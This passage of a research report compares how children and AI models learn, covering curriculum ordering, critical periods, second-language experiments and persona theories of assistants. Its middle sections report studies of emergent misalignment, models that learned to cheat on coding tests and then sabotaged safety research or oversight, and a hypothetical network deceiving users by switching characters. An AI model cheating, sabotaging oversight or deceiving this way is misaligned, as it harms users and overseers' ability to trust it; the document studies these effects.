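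Recent work on pretraining has found mostly limited benefits from ordering text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared five ways of ordering data and six measures of difficulty. Easy-to-hard order sped up the early and middle parts of training. It was most useful as a warm-up before ordinary shuffled training, with lasting improvements of up to 3.5%.

Human judgement may be a better guide to difficulty than simple measures such as sentence length. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics*, Toborek, Müller and colleagues (2025) used articles that people had written for Simple Wikipedia. Adding these articles to the training data brought no clear benefit, but putting them first improved a very small model's predictions. Ordering the data by simple measures gave no consistent gain.

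The effects of teaching order may fade as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes in random order and in three orders based on linguistic measures. All of them went through the same sequence of learning phases, and the curricula changed only how long each phase lasted and which text the model saw during it. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the difference narrowed as model size increased. Sorting the text also changed which sources came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of putting easy language first from that of, for example, training on web pages before scientific papers.

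### The order in which children and models learn

Children and language models can learn things in a similar order for different reasons. The teacher may present the material in that order, the material may contain far more examples of some things than others, or some things may be easier for the learner regardless of their order or frequency.

Chang and Bergen (2022) compared the order in which children and four kinds of language model learn words. Word frequency mattered far more for the models than for the children. How long a word is, how concrete its meaning is, and whether it is a noun or a function word like "the" also had markedly different effects on children and models. The one similarity was that both were slower to learn words that tend to appear in long sentences. All four kinds of model began by guessing common words whatever the context, then took account of the previous word,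 and only later used more of the sentence.

Models rely on frequency because common words give them more chances to correct their predictions. In a million words of text, a word that makes up 5% of the total gives a model 50,000 chances, while one that occurs once per 100,000 words gives it ten. Yet a toddler may say "ball" well before "the". The toddler can see the ball and wants it, and a text-only model has no counterpart to either.

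Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) found a closer match for grammar. They trained 48 small language models, tested them on 96 linguistic skills throughout training, and compared some of the results with the speech of 54 children. The models acquired skills in a consistent order, which partly matched the children's. But the models learned the skills in parallel, since even the ones they acquired last started to improve in the first steps of training.

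The models saw shuffled text, so a teacher's ordering can't explain a sequence that recurred in every run. Wu and colleagues showed, using images, that the learner can affect the order of learning when frequency doesn't. They compared 142 combinations of network design and training method on the same pictures. Networks of similar design learned the pictures in a similar order, while networks of very different design agreed much less. Showing the easy pictures first left this natural order almost unchanged, though showing the hard ones first could alter it.

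This undermines a common argument for child-inspired curricula. Children start by saying simple sentences and progress to complex ones, but the adults around them use complex sentences from the start. Adults adjust their speech to children, but Elman thought it unclear whether this simplifies the grammar. A developer who sorts text from easy to hard is therefore copying the order in which children learn to say sentences rather than the order in which they hear them.

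### Blurred images and childhood cataracts

The evidence for sensitive periods in animals is strong. If an experimenter covers one of a kitten's eyes for long enough early in life, that eye still sees poorly after it is uncovered. Children with cataracts can suffer similar damage, which is worse the earlier and longer the cataract clouds their vision. Biologists usually explain this by chemical changes that open and close periods when the brain is easy to rewire.

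Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, asked whether a network without any such chemistry would show the same effect. They trained networks to recognise objects in images of 32 by 32 pixels. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They varied the number of passes through the blurred data, then always trained for another 160 passes on clear images, so every network had the same amount of clear training.

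The network recovered if the blur was removed early. If the blur lasted more than about 40 to 60 passes through the training data, the damage was permanent, and the final error rate could be up to three times as high. Another test limited the blur to 40 passes and varied when it began. The blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, during the period of fastest learning, and little or none when it began late. Kittens show a similar pattern when an experimenter covers an eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

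Other kinds of disruption help explain why. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did some, but less than blurring them. Blurring does more harm because it trains the network to work without fine detail, while noise teaches it almost nothing about real images. Similarly, animals reared in the dark stay able to adapt for longer than animals reared in light.

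Achille and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They measured how strongly the output depends on the weights, using the trace of a quantity called the *Fisher information*:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. A high value means that small changes in the weights would greatly change the answers. In normal training it rose quickly and then fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur when it was high. A network with blurred images came to depend mostly on its last layer, because the earlier layers had no detail to work with. If the images became clear soon enough, the network reorganised itself to use its middle layers. Later on it no longer did.

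The effect also appeared in networks of other designs, and when the size of each weight change stayed constant. Developers normally make these changes smaller as training proceeds, which alone could otherwise have explained the effect. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found lasting effects when only one of a network's two input pathways received blurred images, a setup closer to a cataract in one eye.

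Early blur may not always be harmful, however. Newborns see very poorly, and Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that this helps them learn to recognise faces as wholes. Children whose cataracts are removed late skip this stage because their eyes have already matured, and they often have lasting trouble with faces. Vogelsang and colleagues found that a network trained on blurred faces and then clear ones handled a range of blur better than one trained only on clear faces. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) argued against early blur. Someone who knew only about the children with cataracts could have predicted either harm or benefit for a network. The prediction depends on how long the blur lasts and on whether the final test uses sharp images or images of varying quality.

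### Learning a second language

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than people who grew up with it. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, but young children can. Researchers studied a group of Koreans whom French families had adopted as children, some as late as age eight, and found that they no longer recognised Korean at all.

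One explanation is that the brain becomes less adaptable as it matures. Another is that learning itself causes the loss, and Elman gave a precise version of this. In networks like his, the size of each weight change is proportional to the slope of a unit's response curve. For a unit with activation $a$ between 0 and 1, the slope is

$$a(1-a).$$

An untrained unit is usually near $a=0.5$, where the slope is 0.25. Training pushes units towards 0 or 1, and at $a=0.99$ the slope is about 0.01, so the same error causes a change 25 times smaller. If this happened in every successful learner, a second language should also be harder for language models to learn once they have mastered a first.

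*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two kinds of model. Some learned German or Finnish together with English from the start, like bilingual children. Others learned German or Finnish first and then switched completely to English, like late learners. The models trained on 600 million tokens of text in each language and went through each text six times.

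The late learners did as well in English as the early bilinguals or better, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Extending the training to 48 passes per language, to give the first language longer to become entrenched, didn't change this. In a further experiment, models that learned English first forgot nearly all of it after switching to another language, unless they continued training on English alongside the new one.

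To reproduce the human pattern, Constantinescu and colleagues had to make the models less adaptable after the first language. They did this with *elastic weight consolidation*, a method that engineers use to stop networks from forgetting. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier learning. In its usual form, training on the second language then minimises

$$L_2(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

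where $L_2$ is the error on the second language, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the first language, $F_i$ is its Fisher information and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a single weight $\theta$ is 0 after training on the first language, and the error on the second language is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. With the penalty, the weight settles at $1/(1+\lambda F)$. If $\lambda F=0.1$, it reaches 0.91 and the old knowledge may be lost. If $\lambda F=9$, it stops at 0.1, and further training won't move it. In the models too, the penalty permanently limited learning of the second language rather than just slowing it.

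| | People | Ordinary models | Models with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a second language harder after the first? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the first language survive a complete switch? | Mostly, in adults | No | Partly |

Fully protecting the first language raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, which means the model gave the correct token, on average, less than a quarter of the probability it would have given without the protection. Constantinescu and colleagues didn't compare the size of this handicap with that of human late learners.

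The experiment refutes the claim that every successful statistical learner must have a critical period for language. It gives only weak support to the idea that biology causes the human critical period, because some learners, possibly including people, might still develop one through experience. The models also judged English grammar correctly only about 75% of the time on a test where people agree with the expected answer 89% of the time, so perhaps they hadn't learned well enough to become resistant to new learning. Earlier studies that did find this resistance used much smaller networks, which may have had less capacity for new knowledge.

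### Networks that become harder to train

A network that adapts easily to one change may lose this ability after many. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, although the later tasks were no harder. Resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented most of the decline. This *loss of plasticity* resembles wear that builds up with use more than it resembles a critical period, which ends at roughly the same age in every healthy kitten.

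Long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune, but for a different reason. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer and colleagues, compared two versions of a model with a billion weights, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the one trained longer scored over 2% lower on several standard tests. The problem was worst when the fine-tuning task differed greatly from pretraining.

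Springer and colleagues found that this happens because long pretraining makes a model *fragile*, so that small changes to its weights damage what it already knows. Someone might have predicted the same outcome from the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, but for the wrong reason, since the saying suggests a learner that has become too rigid to change. A developer who thought the model was rigid might train it harder, which would make the damage worse.

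### Why the comparison held for vision and not for language

Both comparisons predict that a learner that misses some early experience will never fully catch up. The source evidence is stronger for vision than for second languages, because experimenters chose when to cover the kittens' eyes. Researchers don't control when people start a second language, and late starters may also differ in motivation and in how much of the language they hear. But the age effect is well established in people, so this weakness doesn't explain why the effect was missing in the models.

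A better explanation may be that a network misses little by starting a second language late. A model that has learned German has already learned to track subjects, verbs and long sentences, and it can use most of this for English. Constantinescu and colleagues found that models trained first on the programming language Java later did better on English grammar than most models trained first on another human language. Blurred images, by contrast, teach a network to ignore detail it will later need. If this is right, training first on another language is like training first on upside-down images, which did no lasting harm to the vision networks either.

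Researchers could check this by training a language model first on text with scrambled word order and then on normal text. Scrambling would teach the model that word order doesn't matter, much as blur teaches a vision network that detail doesn't exist. Lasting damage would suggest that the damage depends on the kind of early experience, not on whether the network is learning to see or to read.

Children and AI models also differ in how they change with age. Constantinescu and colleagues followed normal practice by raising the step size again when training on the second language began, which may have restored some of the models' adaptability. Parents can't do this for a teenager. The end of a sensitive period in an AI system depends partly on settings the developer chooses, so a forecast of its timing has to include those settings.

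For vision, the networks' results match the kittens' only broadly. Forty passes through a set of images can't be measured against ten days of a kitten's life, and the length of the network's sensitive period changed with its depth and training settings. The comparison correctly suggested that early blur could do permanent damage, but a developer couldn't have used it to work out when in training the blur would do so.

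These results also bear on the prediction by Aydin and colleagues that values a model learns from the beginning will be hard to remove. The language models learned English first and still lost nearly all of it once they were no longer trained on it. They kept it when English stayed in the training data or when a penalty protected the relevant weights. Developers who want early values to last will probably need one of these measures.

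## Why models trained on human text can react as people do

Nearly everything a language model learns in pretraining comes from people's writing, much of which is about how people behave. In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed a theory of how this affects AI assistants, which they call the *persona selection model*. If they are right, some comparisons between models and people are supported by more than resemblance.

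### One character among many

To continue a story, a network has to keep track of what its characters know and want. In one of Anthropic's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A network that writes this plausibly must represent David's motives in some way.

According to the theory, pretraining teaches a network to write many such characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional people and robots from films. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the network writes when it responds to a user. The network is roughly an author and the Assistant is its character, so we can discuss the Assistant's aims and temperament, as we discuss Hamlet's, without deciding whether the network has any of its own. Anthropic does not claim to have originated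 the idea, which others had proposed since at least 2022.

The theory explains why Anthropic's model Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when a user asked why humans crave sugar. Nobody would train an assistant to claim a body, but most of the characters in its pretraining text had one. Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters and places it close to helpful human professionals. The same pattern exists in the pretrained network, before any training to be an assistant.

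The theory's main use is in predicting what training will do. For each training example, Anthropic recommends asking what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, and expects training to make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like Bayes' rule. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer, then

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c).$$

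Suppose the Assistant is either an honest programmer, with probability 0.98, or a malicious one, with probability 0.02. The honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and the malicious one in 50%. Seeing one insecure program raises the probability of malice from 0.02 to about 0.5. But if the user asked for an insecure program to use in a security class, both programmers would supply it, so the probability of malice stays at 0.02.

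### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks. GPT-4o and an open model built for programming showed some of the strongest emergent misalignment, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

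Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The effect therefore depended on the requests as well as the code, as we would expect from the calculation with the two programmers.

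However, that calculation can't be literally correct. A second insecure program would raise the probability of malice to about 98%, and 6,000 would make it practically certain, yet most of the model's answers to ordinary questions weren't misaligned. Anthropic also considers the strict version too strong. The calculation probably fails in part because other characters fit the data just as well, such as someone who is malicious only when programming. The jump from 20% to 65% suggests that the model partly learned to be that character.

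OpenAI researchers soon found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Bad advice in each field caused broad misalignment, but good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The persona account could explain this, because someone who gives absurd advice may be joking. The models trained on absurd advice did give more satirical answers, which the graders counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

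Wang and colleagues then trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in words before it answers, by rewarding it for bad answers. The reward was only a number, so the model had no written examples of bad answers to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". This suggests that the model had already learned the character in pretraining and that the reward only made the model more likely to adopt it.

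Evidence from inside the networks supports this. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features, to find features that had become more active in the misaligned models. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

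### When a model learns to cheat

Betley's experiment used a data set that nobody would choose for a real product. In another 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined a fault that can arise in ordinary development. They let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during the kind of reward training the company uses for its products. Anthropic reports that the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

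After the company's usual safety training, the misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled ordinary chat. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks on its own. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so the model may have learned to behave well in chat without learning to do so when working on its own.

Wang and colleagues, however, found no broad misalignment in a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks during training, though they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The persona account can explain either broad misalignment or its absence, because a person who cheats on a test might be malicious or only lazy. To predict which result training will produce, a forecaster would need to know beforehand what the model associates with cheating.

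### Asking for the bad behaviour

In October 2025 two teams published a remedy that both called *inoculation prompting*. Developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training example, train the model on the same answers as before, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on four faults: cheating on programming problems, relying on a misleading cue when rating restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and writing abusive replies. The method reduced all four. In one experiment, they trained a small model only on programs that cheated by passing the visible test but failing on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems honestly than it had before training. It had presumably learned to write better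 code from the cheating programs without learning to cheat.

The remedy worked much less well when the instruction was unrelated to the fault, such as an instruction not to write in C#. Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the fault before training. The stronger this effect, the better the instruction usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, the instructions had no effect on the model before training, so there was nothing to compare. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

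Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to emergent misalignment by putting the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by three data sets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An instruction worded almost the same as a successful one, but without any mention of faulty code, gave no protection. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in the more realistic setting of MacDiarmid's study.

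### The bully and the school play

Anthropic explains inoculation by comparing it to a child playing a bully in a school play. The child might do much the same things as a real bully, but the context changes what adults' praise reinforces.

Anthropic published the comparison in February 2026, four months after the two papers on inoculation, neither of which uses it in its main text. Betley's experiment with insecure code requested for teaching came even earlier. So the success of inoculation is not evidence that the comparison can predict results. Wichers and colleagues had also already tested several kinds of misconduct, so their results can't count as later confirmation that permission works for misconduct other than cheating.

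The comparison also puts the model in the wrong role, because the theory describes something more like a reader's judgement of the child than the child's own learning. A reader who learns that a boy torments his classmates expects him to be cruel elsewhere, but a reader who learns that he played a bully on stage does not. The network has learned from text to make such judgements about characters, and training applies them to the Assistant.

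There is another explanation of inoculation that doesn't involve character at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. If a network chooses between two answers and gives the training answer a probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its internal score for that answer, the push towards the answer is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log\sigma(z)=1-p.$$

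With $p=0.01$, the push is 0.99. If an instruction raises $p$ to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, so training puts less pressure on the network to change how it behaves without the instruction.

Two of Tan's experiments support this explanation. In the first, the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Speaking Spanish is morally neutral, so inoculation can't work only by excusing bad conduct. In the second, the team taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then also worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar invented link between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

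The two explanations are compatible. A network's predictions about a character determine which answers it treats as unlikely, and for insecure code those predictions probably come from what people have written about programmers. But the explanations lead to different choices in new cases. Someone relying on the school play comparison would look for an instruction that makes the behaviour innocent, whereas Tan's most effective sentence described the model as evil.

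### Where the actor forgets to leave the stage

A child who plays a bully can stop acting like one when the play ends, but Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still show the bad behavior from their training in situations that don't call for it.

The experiment used a data set from earlier work by Betley's group. It contains 3,000 unrelated harmless examples and 90 answers in a distinctive format that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. None of the 90 answers identifies Hitler by itself, but together they suggest him. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers in the same format. The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

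| Test, using the same answer format | No inoculation | Inoculated, instruction absent | Inoculated, instruction restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says its name is Hitler | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models | Nearly 100% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Some of these models also called themselves Hitler after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. An actor might well resume a role on hearing the original stage direction, but that wouldn't explain this response, and a child who heard the same instruction from a teacher wouldn't start bullying people. The models seem to have linked the behaviour to prompts that resemble the training instruction, regardless of what those prompts mean. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured this resemblance by comparing the activity that prompts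 produced inside the models. The closer this activity was to that produced by the training instruction, the more of the suppressed behaviour returned. This measure predicted the effect better than comparing the prompts' wording did.

Models trained on diluted bad data can also misbehave when a prompt resembles that data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22% of the time when the prompt asked for answers laid out like a piece of code. Even Betley's control, which used insecure code meant for teaching, was less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when the question imitated a teacher's request, though GPT-4o hardly did so at all.

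Real post-training may reduce the problem, because models in reward training learn from answers they wrote themselves, usually after reasoning about the task. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reward training, but both features helped in their experiments. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, instead of another model's, reduced the misalignment that the restored instruction produced from about 22% to 12%. In a different model, including the reasoning along with the answers reduced it from 6% to 3%.

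### What the model has learned about people

Norton requires a good analogy to rest on a fact that covers both cases. Earlier comparisons with upbringing mostly lacked one. Nobody could name what a child and a program had in common that would make kindness work on both. For language models, there is now a candidate for such a fact. People share expectations about which traits go together, and their writing reflects those expectations. A network that learns to predict their writing acquires much the same expectations.

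Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, tested whether it does. They started from 77 million ratings in which volunteers placed fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each pair of traits $i$ and $j$, they calculated

$$M_{ij}=\operatorname{corr}(h_i,h_j),$$

where $h_i$ lists the average ratings of 2,000 characters on trait $i$. If people rate brave characters as stubborn too, the entry for bravery and stubbornness is high. They then had a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, write responses typical of each end of each scale, and built a second table in which $h_i$ was the difference in the model's internal activity between the two ends. Across 385 traits, the two tables correlated at 0.77.

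Part of this agreement may come from the method, because the prompts named well-known characters as examples of each trait. When Geng and colleagues left the names out, the correlation on a smaller set of 220 traits fell from 0.78 to 0.64, which is still far above chance. They studied a post-trained model, so their result alone doesn't show that pretraining taught it the pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models represent emotion equally well before and after post-training. This is some evidence that pretraining teaches such patterns, though it concerns emotions rather than traits.

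A network with these expectations can write a resentful character even though it lacks the machinery a child inherits, which answers part of the argument behind the detached lever fallacy. Anthropic concludes from this that if a model's training text suggests the Assistant has been forced into menial work without its consent, the network may write the Assistant as resentful, whether or not anything in the computer suffers.

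But the network has learned people's *impressions* of one another, which can be wrong. The ratings that Geng and colleagues used describe how readers see characters, not how real people's traits combine. One of the data sets that Tan and colleagues used contained no harmful advice or faulty code, only unusual tastes in art, books and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still made the model somewhat misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not. A forecaster who relied on studies of real children would have missed this effect, because such tastes are no reason to expect a child to turn against humanity. Asking what kind of character a novelist gives such tastes to might have worked better.

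Because models learn from human text, training a model on behaviour A is more likely to produce behaviour B if people who hear about A would expect B from the same person. Learning from text doesn't support inferences that depend on how children grow. A teenager's moods change partly because of hormones, and an infant becomes attached to the person who feeds and comforts it. A network can write a convincing teenage character after reading about many teenagers, but it doesn't go through adolescence during training, and warm conversations don't meet any need that would make it attached to its developers. The argument from warm parenting to warm training therefore gains some support if it relies on the model copying people, but none if it relies on attachment.

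The impressions also don't say how far a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures this directly in models. If $p$ is how often a fine-tuned model shows a trait on the subject it trained on, and $q$ is how often it does so on a new subject, the two often fit

$$\Phi^{-1}(q)=a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. With illustrative values of $a=-1$ and $b=1$, a trait that appears in 50% of answers on the training subject would appear in 16% on the new one, and raising the first figure to 84% would raise the second to 50%. A developer who has measured $a$ and $b$ on a few models can estimate the spread in the next without thinking about children or novels.

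### Bees, crows and Yale sweatshirts

Some results don't fit the idea that training selects among ready-made characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking one another for help. In 100 of them, the helper was insulted and from then on gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The stories contained no AI assistants. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on stories without sabotage gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users.

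Another experiment used habits that, unlike a helper's resentment, don't belong to any familiar type of character. In its stories, helpful characters began to talk about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. A reader wouldn't infer from an assistant's helpfulness that it would talk about bees. The stories also weren't examples of how the Assistant answers questions, so on the persona account they should have provided little evidence about it.

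The researchers suggest that a model carries a behaviour from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar. This explanation is broader than the idea that the model chooses a character, and it also fits the triggers that Dubiński found. But the similarity still follows human categories. In one set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on their sweatshirts and coffee cups. The Assistant picked up the habits of helpers from places like Yale 50% of the time and those of helpers from less famous universities 22% of the time. So the finding is stronger evidence against the "selection" in the theory's name than against the claim that models generalise along lines they learned from human writing. How much stories affect models in real training is unclear, because diluting the stories with other text gave mixed results. Simple triggered habits survived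 dilution, but a model without post-training picked up the habits of contrasting characters, such as helpful and dismissive ones, much less.

### Aims outside the character

Even a complete understanding of the Assistant character might not be enough to predict what an AI system does. Anthropic describes a range of views about whether the network itself has aims. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves its own aims. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, and any aims belong to the characters it runs.

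The intermediate view, which is the easiest to overlook, is that a network could deceive users by switching between honest characters. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, neither character would be lying, because Alice would not be answering and Bob would not know about the 2024 Olympics. An investigator looking for a dishonest character would find none, although the system as a whole would be deceiving its users.

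In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless task, and tails that it would have to help poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained network usually gave the two about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected the user's lines as well as the Assistant's. The experiment can't show whether the network acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits spread to other characters.

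The persona account may become less accurate as models get more reward training. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Anthropic's researchers had the impression that their theory predicted behaviour no worse at the end of the year, but they didn't measure this. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models given reward training on problems with checkable answers solved them reliably whatever role the prompt assigned, but could be less convincing in the role, for example as a kindergartener doing mathematics. This evidence is indirect because it concerns roles a user requests, and a model could get worse at playing those while its default character stayed the same. A direct test would be to save copies of one model at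 several points in its reward training, fine-tune each on insecure code, and see whether the resulting misalignment spreads less in the later copies.

### How the comparison scores

The school play comparison is unusually well supported on the questions about causes. Its evidence about children is only common sense, but the comparison mainly depends on a secure finding about how people judge character. When Geng and colleagues split the raters at random, the two halves produced almost identical tables. The counterpart in AI is also better established than in any comparison with animals or upbringing considered so far, because researchers have found features for bad characters inside networks and changed behaviour by adjusting them. This is the intermediate step that comparative process tracing requires.

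The comparison is weaker on critical differences between models and children. Models tie behaviour to superficial cues that a child would ignore, and this can hide a fault from ordinary tests, much as the rats' extra enzyme hid the effect of compactin. The comparison also produced no predictions, and anyone who had used it to predict how the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" would affect an inoculated model would have been wrong.

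Independent evidence for this mechanism is hard to find. Animal studies can't provide it, because the mechanism depends on human writing. Emergent misalignment has appeared in models from several developers, but those models all train on much the same human text, so they may have learned the same associations. A more independent check would be to ask people, before an experiment, what else they would expect from someone who gave the training answers. Researchers could then test whether the model's new faults match that list better than a random one. If they do, developers could use such surveys to screen training data for a few hundred dollars.

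## Giving reasons and choosing early reading

Parents forbid some acts and explain why they are wrong, and they choose many of the books their young children read. Similarly, AI developers have trained models on answers that give moral reasons, and have supplemented pretraining data with text that shows AI systems behaving well.

### Explaining a rule to a child

When a child hits a playmate, a parent can punish the child, turn cold, or explain how much the blow hurt. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called the last of these *inductive discipline*. According to *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood*, he thought it worked better than force or withdrawing love because it makes the child feel guilty out of empathy, which helps the child adopt the parents' values. A child who has adopted them should behave well even when no adult is watching.

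Children whose parents reason with them tend to behave better. *The Interplay of Externalizing Problems and Physical and Inductive Discipline during Childhood* followed 241 children from age 3 to age 10. Mothers who favoured reasoning when their child was 3 reported using less physical punishment when the child was five and a half, and their children had fewer behaviour problems at that age.

The children also seem to have influenced their mothers. In the same study, 3-year-olds whose teachers reported more behaviour problems later received more physical punishment. *The role of harsh parenting practices in early‐ to middle‐childhood socioemotional development* also reports influence in both directions. Conduct problems at age 3 predicted harsher discipline at 5, and harsh discipline predicted later hyperactivity. Hoffman argued in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of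 parent-child interaction* (1975) that the link between discipline and conscience reflects the parents' influence, because parents constrain a child more than the child constrains them. That is a reason to expect parents to have more influence, but it doesn't rule out influence from the child.

Part of a child's influence on parenting comes from inherited temperament. Avinun and Knafo, in *Parenting as a Reaction Evoked by Children's Genotype*, combined 32 twin studies and estimated that children's genes account for 23% of the variation in the parenting they receive. *Temperament Characteristics of Children in Residential Care* reports that care workers reasoned more with fearful children and were more rigid with children who enjoyed intense excitement. Shared genes probably don't explain this, since care workers aren't normally related to the children. Fearful children may get more explanations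 because a quiet word is enough for them.

Temperament may also affect which kind of parenting works. In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at age four among children who had been fearful toddlers. Among fearless children, a secure and responsive bond with the mother predicted it instead. Which parent uses forceful control matters as well. In *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, forceful control by mothers was associated with worse results on all three measures of the child's behaviour, but forceful control by fathers was associated with worse results on only one.

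Experiments could settle which way the influence runs, but they have mostly tested other things. Cheung, Harden and Tucker-Drob (2016) cite evidence that training parents helps their children, and that training only the children in social skills improves the parenting they get. Leijten, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analyses*, reviewed trials of parenting programmes and concluded that the key techniques for reducing disruptive behaviour seem to be positive reinforcement and non-violent discipline, such as letting a child face the natural consequences of an act. This doesn't refute Hoffman, because disruptive behaviour is not the same as conscience, but it leaves the evidence for explanation in particular mostly correlational.

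### Training on refusals and on reasons

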